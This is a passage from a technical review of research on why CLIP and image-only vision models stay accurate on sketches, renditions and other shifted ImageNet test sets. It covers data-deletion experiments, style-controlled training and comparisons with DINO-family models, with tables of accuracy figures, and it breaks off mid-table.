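These arguments are fairly convincing about the position of the lines, but they don't show which source would give the most accurate model at 400 million pairs. Nguyen and colleagues trained on 1 million to 15 million pairs from each source and found that error fell at very different rates depending on the test set. LAION and CC-12M had similar effective robustness but behaved differently when data were scarce. A less robust source could therefore still give a more accurate model under distribution shift if its accuracy rose faster with more data.

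The best mixture may also change with the length of training. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argues that a filter's threshold should depend on the amount of training compute, and estimates a mixture's accuracy from how each pool of data behaves by itself. A threshold or mixing ratio tuned on 15 million pairs may be wrong for a run 30 times as large.

The lines are also less certain for weak models. The theory predicts that the lines all meet at the accuracy of random guessing, but Nguyen and colleagues covered only models with at least 10% accuracy on ImageNet and left weaker ones for later work.

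## Removing training images that resemble the test images

Sketches and renditions count as shifted images because they look unlike ImageNet's photographs, but they may resemble images in LAION. LAION comes from the open web, where drawings, toys and tattoos are common, and the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch came from a Google image search. A CLIP model that does well on sketches may therefore have trained on those sketches or similar ones. How far it scores above the ImageNet trend line would then be a poor guide to how well it handles unfamiliar images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing images similar to the test images from LAION and retraining CLIP.

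### How close LAION comes to the test images

The researchers first measured how alike two images were by the cosine similarity between their embeddings in a CLIP model, ViT-B/16+. They counted two images as near-duplicates (copies apart from a small shift or crop) if their distance in this space was under 0.05. The table gives the number of test images with a near-duplicate in each training set.

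| Test set | Images | Near-duplicate in ImageNet | Near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

About 3.1% of the sketches have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. By themselves, these near-duplicates could raise CLIP's accuracy on sketches by at most about 3.1 points, and only if CLIP got every duplicated sketch right and would otherwise have got them all wrong.

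Looser resemblance is more common. The sketches and renditions are generally closer to LAION than to ImageNet, while ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are about equally close to both. Resemblance could therefore explain CLIP's advantage on sketches and renditions, but little of its advantage on the unusual viewpoints in ObjectNet.

Accuracy also rises with resemblance to the training images. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose nearest LAION image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a similarity close to 1. This doesn't prove that lookalikes cause the higher accuracy, since a plain drawing of a common object is easy to recognise and also likely to have lookalikes on the web. Even the 35% is higher than the 27.6% that a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored on the whole set.

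### Deleting the closest images

To test directly whether CLIP's robustness came from training images that resemble the test images, Mayilvahanan and colleagues made LAION as unlike each test set as ImageNet is. They first removed duplicates and near-identical images from LAION, which left 199.8 million pairs and lowered a ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy only from 62.9% to 62.1%. They then added ImageNet's training images, captioned "a photo of a" plus the class name, so that the larger training set contained the smaller one.

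Let s(t, x) be the similarity of test image t and training image x. For every test image, the researchers found the most similar photograph in ImageNet:

m(t) = max s(t, x), over all x in ImageNet

They then deleted every LAION image x for which s(t, x) was greater than m(t) for at least one test image t. Suppose that t is a sketch of a drake and its nearest ImageNet photograph has a similarity of 0.55 to it (an invented figure). Every LAION image with a similarity above 0.55 to that sketch is deleted, probably including many other drawings of ducks. A sketch of a giraffe, which isn't one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, is more likely to remain. After the deletion, no test image has a closer neighbour in LAION than it has in ImageNet.

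Finally, they trained a ViT-B/32 CLIP model from random weights for 32 epochs on the remaining data. They trained one model for each of six test sets, with that set's lookalikes removed, and another with the lookalikes of all six removed. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent. The last row is the ResNet-101, trained with labels on ImageNet alone.

| Lookalikes deleted for | Images deleted | ImageNet | Sketch | R | A | V2 | ObjectNet |
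|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 59.7 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet validation | 377,000 | 68.6 | 49.6 | 72.7 | 23.5 | 59.5 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 59.5 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 139,000 | 68.9 | 50.3 | 72.4 | 23.0 | 60.1 | 44.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 274,000 | 68.8 | 50.5 | 72.6 | 23.2 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
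| ObjectNet | 266,000 | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 22.7 | 59.4 | 43.7 |
| All six | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 58.6 | 44.4 |
| ResNet-101 on ImageNet | | 77.2 | 27.6 | 39.8 | 4.5 | 65.6 | 36.6 |

Removing the training images that resembled ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points and on renditions, some of which are sketches, by 3.6 points. Removing the images that resembled each of the four sets of ordinary photographs deleted fewer than 400,000 images each time and changed every score by less than 1.5 points, sometimes upwards, which gives a rough idea of the noise between runs. The drop on sketches is well outside that range, so training on images similar to the test images does help.

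Training images that resemble the test images (lookalikes) don't help enough to explain CLIP's robustness. Based on the trend line, an ImageNet model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet should classify roughly 14% of the sketches correctly. The CLIP model trained without lookalikes got 44.8%, about 31 points more. Before the lookalikes were removed, the difference was about 36 points, so they account for about a seventh of it. The ResNet-101 is at least 8 points better on ImageNet than any of these CLIP models, but at least 16 points worse on sketches.

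The result is similar over all five shifted sets. Using the trend line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted to the average of the five, the model trained on everything has an effective robustness of about 21 points, and the model trained without the lookalikes of all six sets has about 19. When ImageNet's photographs were left out of the training data, the pattern changed little, and accuracy on sketches fell from 48.6% to 43.2%.

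### Pruning by broad similarity

The result of the precise deletion may seem to conflict with another experiment in the same study, in which the choice of images to delete strongly affected accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ranked all the LAION images by similarity to a test set and deleted 50, 100 or 150 million, starting with either the most similar or the least similar. They also deleted the same numbers at random. Accuracy fell much faster when they deleted the most similar images first than when they deleted images at random.

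These cuts were 6 to 18 times as large as the precise deletion for sketches, which removed 8.3 million images, and they removed far more than the lookalikes. Deleting the 100 million images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch presumably removes most pictures of ImageNet's objects in any style. Accuracy did fall on many of the ImageNet-based test sets, whichever one the researchers had used to choose which images to delete.

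Which training images are useful depends on the test. The pattern was often reversed on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN), which are very unlike ImageNet. Deleting images similar to ImageNet's sometimes raised accuracy there, and deleting dissimilar ones sometimes lowered it. The images nearest to the ImageNet test sets are therefore not simply LAION's best images for every task.

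Deleting the images least similar to the test images barely lowered accuracy until only 100 million were left. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore built a core set of the 100 million pairs closest to all six test sets. A model trained on it averaged 50.7% accuracy, the same as the model trained on 199.8 million pairs and close to the 51.1% of one trained on all of LAION-400M. A model trained on a set of the same size, chosen by removing redundant images without using the test sets, averaged 43.7%.

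The core set is not a better general training set, and the researchers don't recommend it as one. They chose its images by looking at the test images, so it shows only how much of LAION is irrelevant to these six tests.

### What the deletion left in place

The precise deletion equalises the distance from each test image to its nearest training image, but not the number of training images just beyond that distance. After the deletion for ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was more than 90% of the cutoff, whereas ImageNet had 131,000. Many of those LAION images could be drawings.

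Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their method left sketches of other animals and objects in the training set, and that CLIP might combine these with photographs to recognise a sketch of a dog. Removing all sketches would have required a classifier for the whole style, and they doubted that anyone could define exactly what qualified. They were unsure, for example, whether a tattoo or a small sketch on an object in a photograph should count.

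In 2024 Mayilvahanan and colleagues, an overlapping team, built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, which separated LAION's photographs from its renditions. They applied it to the training set from which the earlier study had removed lookalikes of all six test sets. At least 6.4% of the 187 million remaining pairs, or more than 11 million images, were still clear renditions, compared with 7.9% before the deletion. The deletion had therefore removed only a minority of the clear renditions, so it tested the effect of lookalikes rather than the effect of the style.

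### Removing renditions altogether

The 2024 study separated natural images from renditions by texture. Images with fine-grained texture counted as natural, even with a filter or watermark, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A third label, "ambiguous", covered mixtures of the two, images made up mainly of text, and other hard cases, such as a tattoo with much of the hand visible. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by this rule, and the study used 13,000 of them to train its classifiers.

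The team cared more about keeping the natural and rendition sets clean than making them complete, so they set the classifiers' thresholds such that, on held-out data, 98% of the images accepted into each set belonged there. At those thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in that data. Nearly 64% of the 199.7 million LAION images ended up in neither set.

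The test sets also contained images of the wrong kind. With ordinary thresholds, the classifiers labeled only 64% of ImageNet-R as renditions and 10% as photographs. A model that has never trained on a drawing can classify those photographs correctly, so the researchers built cleaned versions of the tests. On the cleaned rendition tests, CLIP trained only on photographs scored 17.8% instead of 22.0%, while the models that had trained on some renditions stayed at about 40%.

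Training on more photographs did not make up for the lack of drawings. At every training set size, the models trained on photographs were only about 0.4 times as accurate on most of the cleaned rendition tests as the models trained on random samples. They did as well or better on the photograph tests.

Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the models trained only on photographs were about as far above the ImageNet line as the models trained on ordinary LAION. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, they were much closer to it. The researchers concluded that training on web data gives only an illusion of generalising to new domains. That is a fair description of their results on renditions, but it is too strong for the photograph tests, where removing drawings from the training data made little difference.

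The photographs and renditions probably show different mixtures of objects, and the experiment did not control for this. The photograph-only set also lacks ambiguous images as well as renditions. But adding back only clear renditions restored the accuracy, so the missing renditions are the most likely explanation for the drop.

The models did learn something about drawings from photographs. In a further experiment, the team added renditions step by step to sets of photographs of various sizes. The models that began with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. A model seems to learn most of what a duck looks like from photographs and then needs some drawings to connect drawn ducks with photographed ones.

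### Sketches of other things

That account leaves open which drawings a model needs. If it must have seen drawings of the same objects as in the test, it is puzzling that deleting the closest sketches did so little damage in the 2023 result. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using small models and training sets they could fully control. They started from ImageNet-Captions and added images from DomainNet, which covers about 345 kinds of object in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles.

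They held back one group of classes for testing and varied the other training images, keeping the training sets comparable in size. The table gives accuracy in per cent on sketches of the held-back classes. All the models trained on photographs of these classes.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
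| The four other styles | 30.1 |
| The four other styles, sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The four other styles, sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| The four other styles, sketches including the tested classes | 44.3 |

A model trained on photographs alone scored 19.5%, and one trained on sketches of the tested classes scored 44.3%. Adding clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles to the photographs, but no sketches, raised the score by more than 10 points. Also adding sketches of unrelated objects raised it to 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap between the two.

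In the second row, training on sketches of some DomainNet classes unexpectedly did not help with sketches of others. The zero-shot test offers every DomainNet class as an answer, and Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model that has seen sketches of only one group of classes may learn the shortcut that a sketch always belongs to that group. When they replaced the training sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch, whose classes were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose by about 8 to 9 points.

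The models failed on doodles in classes they had not trained on as doodles. In one run, they got 1.7% of these right, compared with 50.7% in the classes they had trained on as doodles. Captions that named the style did not cause this, because the models got only 0.7% right when those captions were removed. Inside the image encoder, doodles shared fewer neurons and features with the other styles, so the models seem to have learned to handle them separately. The findings on sketches are more reliable because they held up with two larger base sets, two other image encoders and the sigmoid loss, but all the training sets were small, from about 0.5 million to 10 million images.

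Kempf and colleagues use these results to reinterpret the 2023 deletion. They liken LAION without the lookalikes to the training set in the 36.9% row, which has many styles and includes sketches of other things, and the full LAION to the set in the 44.3% row. They suggest that CLIP kept most of its accuracy after the deletion by combining objects it knew from photographs with a style it knew from other drawings, but say that further analysis would have to rule out other causes.

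The two deletion studies are therefore compatible. Near-copies of the test images add a few points of accuracy. Including drawings, whatever they show, seems to add far more, and CLIP trained without drawings does badly on them. It is unclear whether the same holds for unusual viewpoints and cluttered rooms. These studies did not remove all the oddly angled photographs from LAION, and those would be hard to identify.

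One of Kempf and colleagues' results goes against the view that language hardly matters. They trained ordinary classifiers with labels on the combined classes of ImageNet and DomainNet. Like CLIP, these classifiers became more robust as the researchers added styles, but they were always less robust than CLIP. Kempf and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's richer captions. That explanation is uncertain. The DomainNet images had only template captions, so the richer text could come only from the Flickr captions in ImageNet-Captions, which gave Fang and colleagues' models no clear benefit. CLIP and the classifiers also used different loss functions.

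CLIP's accuracy on a concept depends on both whether and how often the concept appears in its training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a concept rises linearly only as the number of training examples grows exponentially, and that average accuracy is lowest for concepts with no examples. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP is also better at recognising objects in new combinations when each object appeared more often in pretraining.

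### Making a trained model forget

Retraining CLIP without a style takes a lot of compute. The 2024 study used about 8,000 GPU-hours for some 28 small models. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried a substitute that needs less compute, making a trained CLIP ViT-B/32 forget DomainNet. They attached a small classifier to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, and trained the image encoder to make the classifier fail. They also kept training on 595,000 ordinary captioned images so that the model would retain its other abilities. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

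| Test set | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet doodles | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |

This is a weak substitute for removing a style. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell by about 12 points, but accuracy on its photographs fell too, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was less than 1 point lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. It should have been much lower if the model had lost the ability to recognize sketches in general, so the model seems to have lost some ability with DomainNet's particular images. Son and colleagues describe the model as an approximation and use it mainly to compare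 fine-tuning methods.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, changed the test instead of the training data. They argue that LAION already contains the noise, blur and compression marks used in older tests with edited images, and they show examples. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. Across nine models pretrained on LAION's larger successor, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the new test, compared with about 10 on other common tests of robustness. The unfamiliar distortions made the test harder, but some of the 58 models they tried still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. Success on these distortions may not carry over to drawings or changes in viewpoint.

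### CLIP as the judge of similarity

In their 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a CLIP model to identify training images that resembled the test images. Researchers have found that CLIP's similarity scores agree well with human judgement, and the removed images do look similar to the test images, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that they found them all. If the model missed some, removing every similar image would lower accuracy on sketches by more than 5.4 points.

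They checked whether the choice of CLIP model for measuring similarity mattered by using a larger one, a ViT-L/14, to recompute each test image's similarity to its nearest ImageNet photograph. The two sets of similarities had rank correlations between 0.80 (ObjectNet) and 0.93 (ImageNet's validation set and ImageNetV2), where 1 means the same order. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular CLIP model, but this check can't reveal a weakness that CLIP models share. Such a weakness is possible because they all learn from captions, which tend to describe what a picture shows more than how someone made it. An image-only model such as DINO would have been a more independent check.

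The same doubt applies to the link between similarity and accuracy. When CLIP embeds a sketch well, it is likely to place the sketch near other pictures of the same object and also to classify it correctly. Some of the rise from 35% to 69% may therefore reflect how well CLIP models handle a given sketch, regardless of what the training set contains.

The 2024 classifiers are also fine-tuned CLIP models, but they were trained on human labels. Two more annotators from the team relabelled 3,000 of the test images, and the majority label matched the original on 93% of them. Measured against the majority labels, the precision of the two classifiers was 95% for photographs and 97% for renditions.

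## Models trained on web images without text

If the training images explain CLIP's robustness, a model that learns from similar images without any text should be robust too. The SimCLR encoder trained on Flickr photographs was robust in a small test of this idea, though its final classifier still learned from labels taken from captions. Researchers have since trained much larger image-only models, some on billions of web images, and the best come close to image-text models on the shifted test sets. However, few comparisons use models that differ only in whether they trained with text, and those that do have used weak tests of robustness.

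### One network, three sets of images

Goyal, Duval and colleagues at Meta compared image sources without using text in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022). They used the clustering method SwAV to train the same convolutional network, with 693 million parameters, separately on standard ImageNet, on the larger ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and on a billion public Instagram images. They picked the Instagram images at random, without filtering them by content, and call the models trained on them SEER.

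All the networks were then fully fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column gives effective robustness in percentage points, measured against the trend line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted to average accuracy on the five shifted sets.

| Pretraining | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
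| ImageNet, with labels | 82.1 | 71.3 | 41.0 | 27.7 | 44.1 | 21.6 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet, images only | 82.9 | 71.8 | 42.8 | 32.0 | 44.7 | 28.0 | 1.1 |
| Larger ImageNet, images only | 83.9 | 73.3 | 47.8 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 37.8 | 5.2 |
| Instagram, images only | 84.5 | 74.7 | 51.0 | 40.2 | 54.3 | 43.6 | 7.8 |
| Instagram, 10-billion-parameter network | 85.8 | 76.2 | 56.1 | 45.6 | 60.2 | 52.7 | 11.2 |

Training on ImageNet's photographs without their labels raises effective robustness by less than 2 points. Replacing those photographs with Instagram's adds nearly 7 more points, and neither change involves captions. The Instagram set is also about 800 times as large as ImageNet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of image from the effect of the number of images. Ramanujan and colleagues found that the number of images matters when a model is pretrained on one distribution and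 then fine-tuned on another, as these models were.

The choice of method and network can matter about as much as the images. Goyal and colleagues also tested a wide ResNet-200 pretrained on ImageNet alone with BYOL, another image-only method. It scored 43.0% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as the smaller Instagram model, and its effective robustness is about 6 points. The effect of the data is therefore clearest when the network and method stay the same, as in the middle three rows.

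The larger Instagram network is more robust than the smaller one, although a bigger model normally just moves up its trend line. Goyal and colleagues argue that a network without enough capacity learns only the most common subjects in an unfiltered collection. They also checked whether the Instagram models were more robust because they handled the position and orientation of objects better. This is unlikely, because the smaller one did about as well as a network trained on ImageNet labels. With a classifier fitted to frozen features, it identified the position of simple drawn shapes 95.5% of the time, against 95.1% for the ImageNet network, and their orientation 75.9% of the time, against 75.8%. Goyal and colleagues credit the variety of the Instagram images instead, but did not test its effect separately.

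SEER remains well behind CLIP on drawings. Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned version of OpenAI's best CLIP model has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the 10-billion-parameter SEER model (86.2% against 85.8%), with an image encoder less than a thirtieth the size. It leads by only 3 points on ObjectNet, but by 12 on ImageNet-Sketch and 24 on ImageNet-R. SEER's Instagram images probably include drawings less often than CLIP's web images do, which would explain this pattern. Captions may also have helped CLIP connect drawings with photographs, which would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations requires training both kinds of model on the same images.

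### CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images

Liu and colleagues ran that comparison with DINO, an image-only method in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network. The two networks receive different crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINO doesn't push the representations of different images apart, so it needs no mismatched pairs.

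They trained a ViT-B/16 with each method for 20 epochs on the same 10 million DataComp images, using the same optimiser and learning rate. CLIP also received the captions. They then froze the encoders and fitted linear probes. For reference, the table includes the released versions of both models. The released DINO was trained only on ImageNet photographs. Figures are percentages.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Cars | Birds | Flowers |
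|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 10 million images | 65.8 | 53.0 | 90.7 | 82.8 | 74.7 | 52.3 | 78.7 |
| DINO, 10 million images | 66.4 | 53.5 | 92.1 | 86.0 | 54.1 | 43.0 | 80.7 |
| CLIP, released | 79.5 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 87.3 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 89.7 |
| DINO, released | 76.1 | 65.5 | 93.5 | 84.7 | 61.2 | 71.0 | 83.2 |

The two controlled models perform almost equally on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. DINO lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and its re-collected version, CIFAR-10.1 (6.1 points against 7.9). Liu and colleagues conclude that language makes little difference to robustness and that the scale of the training data determines it.

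This is weaker support than it seems, because the controlled CLIP and DINO models are both only about as robust as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Measured against the ImageNetV2 trend line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, the CLIP model has an effective robustness of 0.2 points and the DINO model has none. Liu and colleagues also kept the number of images fixed, so their experiment doesn't test the effect of scale.

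This test would probably miss a real difference between the controlled models, because it ranks two released models in the wrong order. OpenAI's CLIP is 0.8 points above the line, while DINO, which trained only on ImageNet's photographs, is 1.4 points above it.

Two features of the test cause this. OpenAI's own experiment showed that fitting a probe on ImageNet's labels removes nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so a probe can hide an encoder's advantage. Nguyen and colleagues also found, using six web collections, that models trained on different sources hardly differ in robustness on ImageNetV2. Results on sketches, renditions or ObjectNet would have been more informative, but Liu and colleagues did not report them.

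Their other tests do show an effect of captions. CLIP beat DINO by 20.6 points at telling car models apart and by 9.3 points on bird species, although DINO was 2 points better on flowers. A caption that names a car model trains the encoder to pick up small differences between cars, which two crops of one photograph cannot do.

Liu and colleagues also searched the training images for pairs that scored as very similar under one encoder but not the other. Pairs that only CLIP matched tended to share an object or text, while those that only DINO matched tended to share colours or visual style. In a small follow-up with images of different letters and digits, the average similarity between images was 0.877 for DINO and 0.713 for CLIP, so CLIP distinguished them better. With plain patterns such as grids and dots, the averages were 0.478 for DINO and 0.497 for CLIP, a difference too small to mean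 much.

DINO's sensitivity to style could hurt it under distribution shift, because an encoder that groups pictures by style may place a drawn duck near other drawings and far from photographed ducks. ImageNetV2 contains only photographs, so testing on it can't reveal this weakness. Results from a run on 10 million images also may not hold with far more data.

### The same comparison with two billion images

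Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained CLIP models and image-only models on the same 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of the data behind CLIP. The CLIP models also received the text paired with each image. The image-only models, called Web-DINO, used DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also trains the network to fill in the features of hidden image patches. Both kinds were Vision Transformers, trained in sizes of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion parameters.

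The main test was visual question answering. Fan and colleagues froze each image encoder, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B Instruct, and averaged accuracy over 16 sets of questions about pictures. They also fitted ImageNet probes to the Web-DINO encoders. The table gives both accuracies, in per cent, for encoders trained with one pass through the images.

| Parameters | CLIP, questions | Web-DINO, questions | Web-DINO, ImageNet probe |
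|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | 84.7 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 | 85.2 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | 85.7 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | 86.0 |

CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, whereas Web-DINO improved with each increase in size and overtook CLIP at 5 billion. Training the largest Web-DINO for four passes raised its score on the questions to 55.2% and its ImageNet accuracy to 86.5%. A released MetaCLIP model trained on 12.8 billion pairs had about the same ImageNet accuracy, 86.4%. Captions seem to help small models most, and image-only training needs larger models and more examples to reach the same level.

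Web-DINO's accuracy depended heavily on its training images. Models trained on ImageNet instead of web images scored between 46.0% and 46.4% on the questions, whether they had 1 billion parameters or 5 billion. Fan and colleagues also used a small image-and-text model to find the 1.3% of web images that showed charts, tables or documents, and trained a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO on those alone, repeating them to keep the total number of training examples the same. Its accuracy on questions about charts and written text rose from 26.8% to 40.4%, past the 36.1% of the CLIP model trained on the full dataset. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reading text in pictures had been CLIP's clearest advantage over DINO when connected to a language model (47.5% against 40.0%). Changing the training images can evidently supply an ability that seemed to need language.

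Text still influenced Web-DINO indirectly. MetaCLIP follows OpenAI's procedure of choosing image-text pairs by searching the text for listed terms, so Web-DINO learned only from images whose captions contained those terms. The Flickr photographs in Fang and colleagues' experiment were also selected by their text.

Fan and colleagues did not report accuracy on sketches, renditions or unusual viewpoints. Another group at Meta later tested the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO on such images while evaluating its own image-only model, but did not include the CLIP models trained on the same 2 billion images. The best-controlled large comparison therefore has robustness results only for Web-DINO.

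### DINOv3 on the harder test sets

That group's model, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DINOv3*, has 6.7 billion parameters and extends the DINOv2 method. Its training images came mainly from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images, the same kind of source as SEER's, but this time the researchers selected them. They grouped the pool into clusters of similar images and sampled evenly across the clusters, which left 1.689 billion images with better coverage of rare subjects. They then added images that resembled those in several standard data sets, and some public data sets, including ImageNet without its labels. One training step in ten used only ImageNet images.

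The table gives their linear-probe results in per cent. Perception Encoder, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are image-text models, and the others learned from images alone. The last column averages the five shifted sets.

| Encoder | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 84.6 | 81.8 |
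| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 76.4 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 71.6 | 71.6 |

DINOv3 nearly matches the best image-text models on every set. It trails them by about 1 point on renditions and half a point on sketches, so an image-only method can recognise drawings despite any sensitivity to style. It also beats EVA-CLIP, an 18-billion-parameter image-text model, on all five sets. ImageNetV2 again shows almost no difference between the encoders. All six are between 0.1 and 1.4 points above the ImageNetV2 trend line, while their ObjectNet scores span 14 points.

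Web-DINO can be roughly compared with OpenAI's CLIP. The linear classifier that Wortsman and colleagues fitted to OpenAI's best CLIP model scored 85.2% on ImageNet and averaged 72.6% under distribution shift, while Web-DINO scored 85.9% and 71.6%. Web-DINO scored 5 points higher on sketches and 2.5 points higher on ObjectNet, but nearly 10 points lower on renditions. It is more than twenty times as large as CLIP's image encoder and took larger input images, both of which should favour it. Image-only training on CLIP-like data thus seems to produce most of CLIP's robustness under a probe, but with much more computation.

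DINOv3's size doesn't explain its results. Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller networks to imitate the large one and compared them with image-text models of the same size. Among ViT-L encoders, DINOv3 scored 88.1% on ImageNet-R and 74.8% on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 scored 89.2% and 75.0%, and Perception Encoder 87.7% and 74.9%. Among ViT-B encoders, SigLIP 2's lead over DINOv3 was larger, at 3.9 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ObjectNet, though the two were equally accurate on ImageNet's test images with corrected labels.

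They also trained a ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, in the same way, and compared it with the standard version, which was trained with labels on the larger ImageNet. With 256-pixel images, the standard version was slightly more accurate on ImageNet's corrected labels (89.6% against 88.9%), but it scored 58.4% on renditions, against 81.3% for the DINOv3 version. The two versions have the same architecture and neither trained on captions, so neither architecture nor language can explain the 23-point difference. The training images are the most obvious cause, but the DINOv3 version also learned from a much larger teacher model.

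#### How the researchers chose the images

Siméoni and colleagues tested their selection of images in shorter runs, training with the same method on four image sets. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent. Of the five shifted test sets, they used only ObjectNet here.

| Training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram pool, unselected | 84.8 | 70.3 |
| Sampled evenly across clusters | 85.4 | 72.3 |
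| Chosen for similarity to standard data sets | 86.7 | 70.7 |
| Mixture used for DINOv3 | 87.2 | 72.8 |

Choosing images that resemble standard data sets raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points and ObjectNet accuracy by only 0.4. Sampling evenly across clusters raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 2.0. These are small differences between single runs, but they fit the view that broader coverage helps with unfamiliar pictures while ImageNet-like images help mainly on ImageNet.

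DINOv2 learned from 142 million images. About 14 million were ImageNet images, and the researchers chose another 98 million for their similarity to ImageNet images, so almost four-fifths of the collection is ImageNet or close to it. This selection may explain why DINOv2 has higher ImageNet accuracy than Web-DINO but scores 3 points lower on ObjectNet. DINOv2 is a poor example of a model trained on ordinary web images, and DINOv3 is too, to a lesser degree.

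### Attaching a text encoder to a frozen image model

On the shifted ImageNet sets, all these image-only models used classifiers fitted to ImageNet's labels. A zero-shot test avoids these classifiers, but an image-only model cannot compare a picture with a class name. A method called LiT solves this by training a text encoder to match the frozen image model, much as Huang and colleagues did for SuperClass.

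This can work only if an image-only model already arranges images in a way that text can match. Fan and colleagues measured how well image embeddings agreed with a language model's representations of the matching Wikipedia captions, without training the models further. Agreement was higher for Web-DINO than for DINOv2 and rose most when the model trained on more images. Training on web images alone therefore seems to teach a model some of the distinctions that people make in words.

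Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues applied the strategy to DINOv2 in *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024). They found that plain LiT did badly on tasks that label each part of an image, so they matched the text to a summary of the whole image combined with the average of its patch features. They also selected the training pairs by both image and text. Training the resulting model, dino.txt, took a fraction of the computation needed to train CLIP.

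The table compares dino.txt with image-text models of the same size, all tested zero-shot, using figures from Siméoni and colleagues. The first row shows Goyal and colleagues' network, which was trained on ImageNet labels and has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as dino.txt. Figures are in per cent.

| Model | ImageNet | R | ObjectNet | A |
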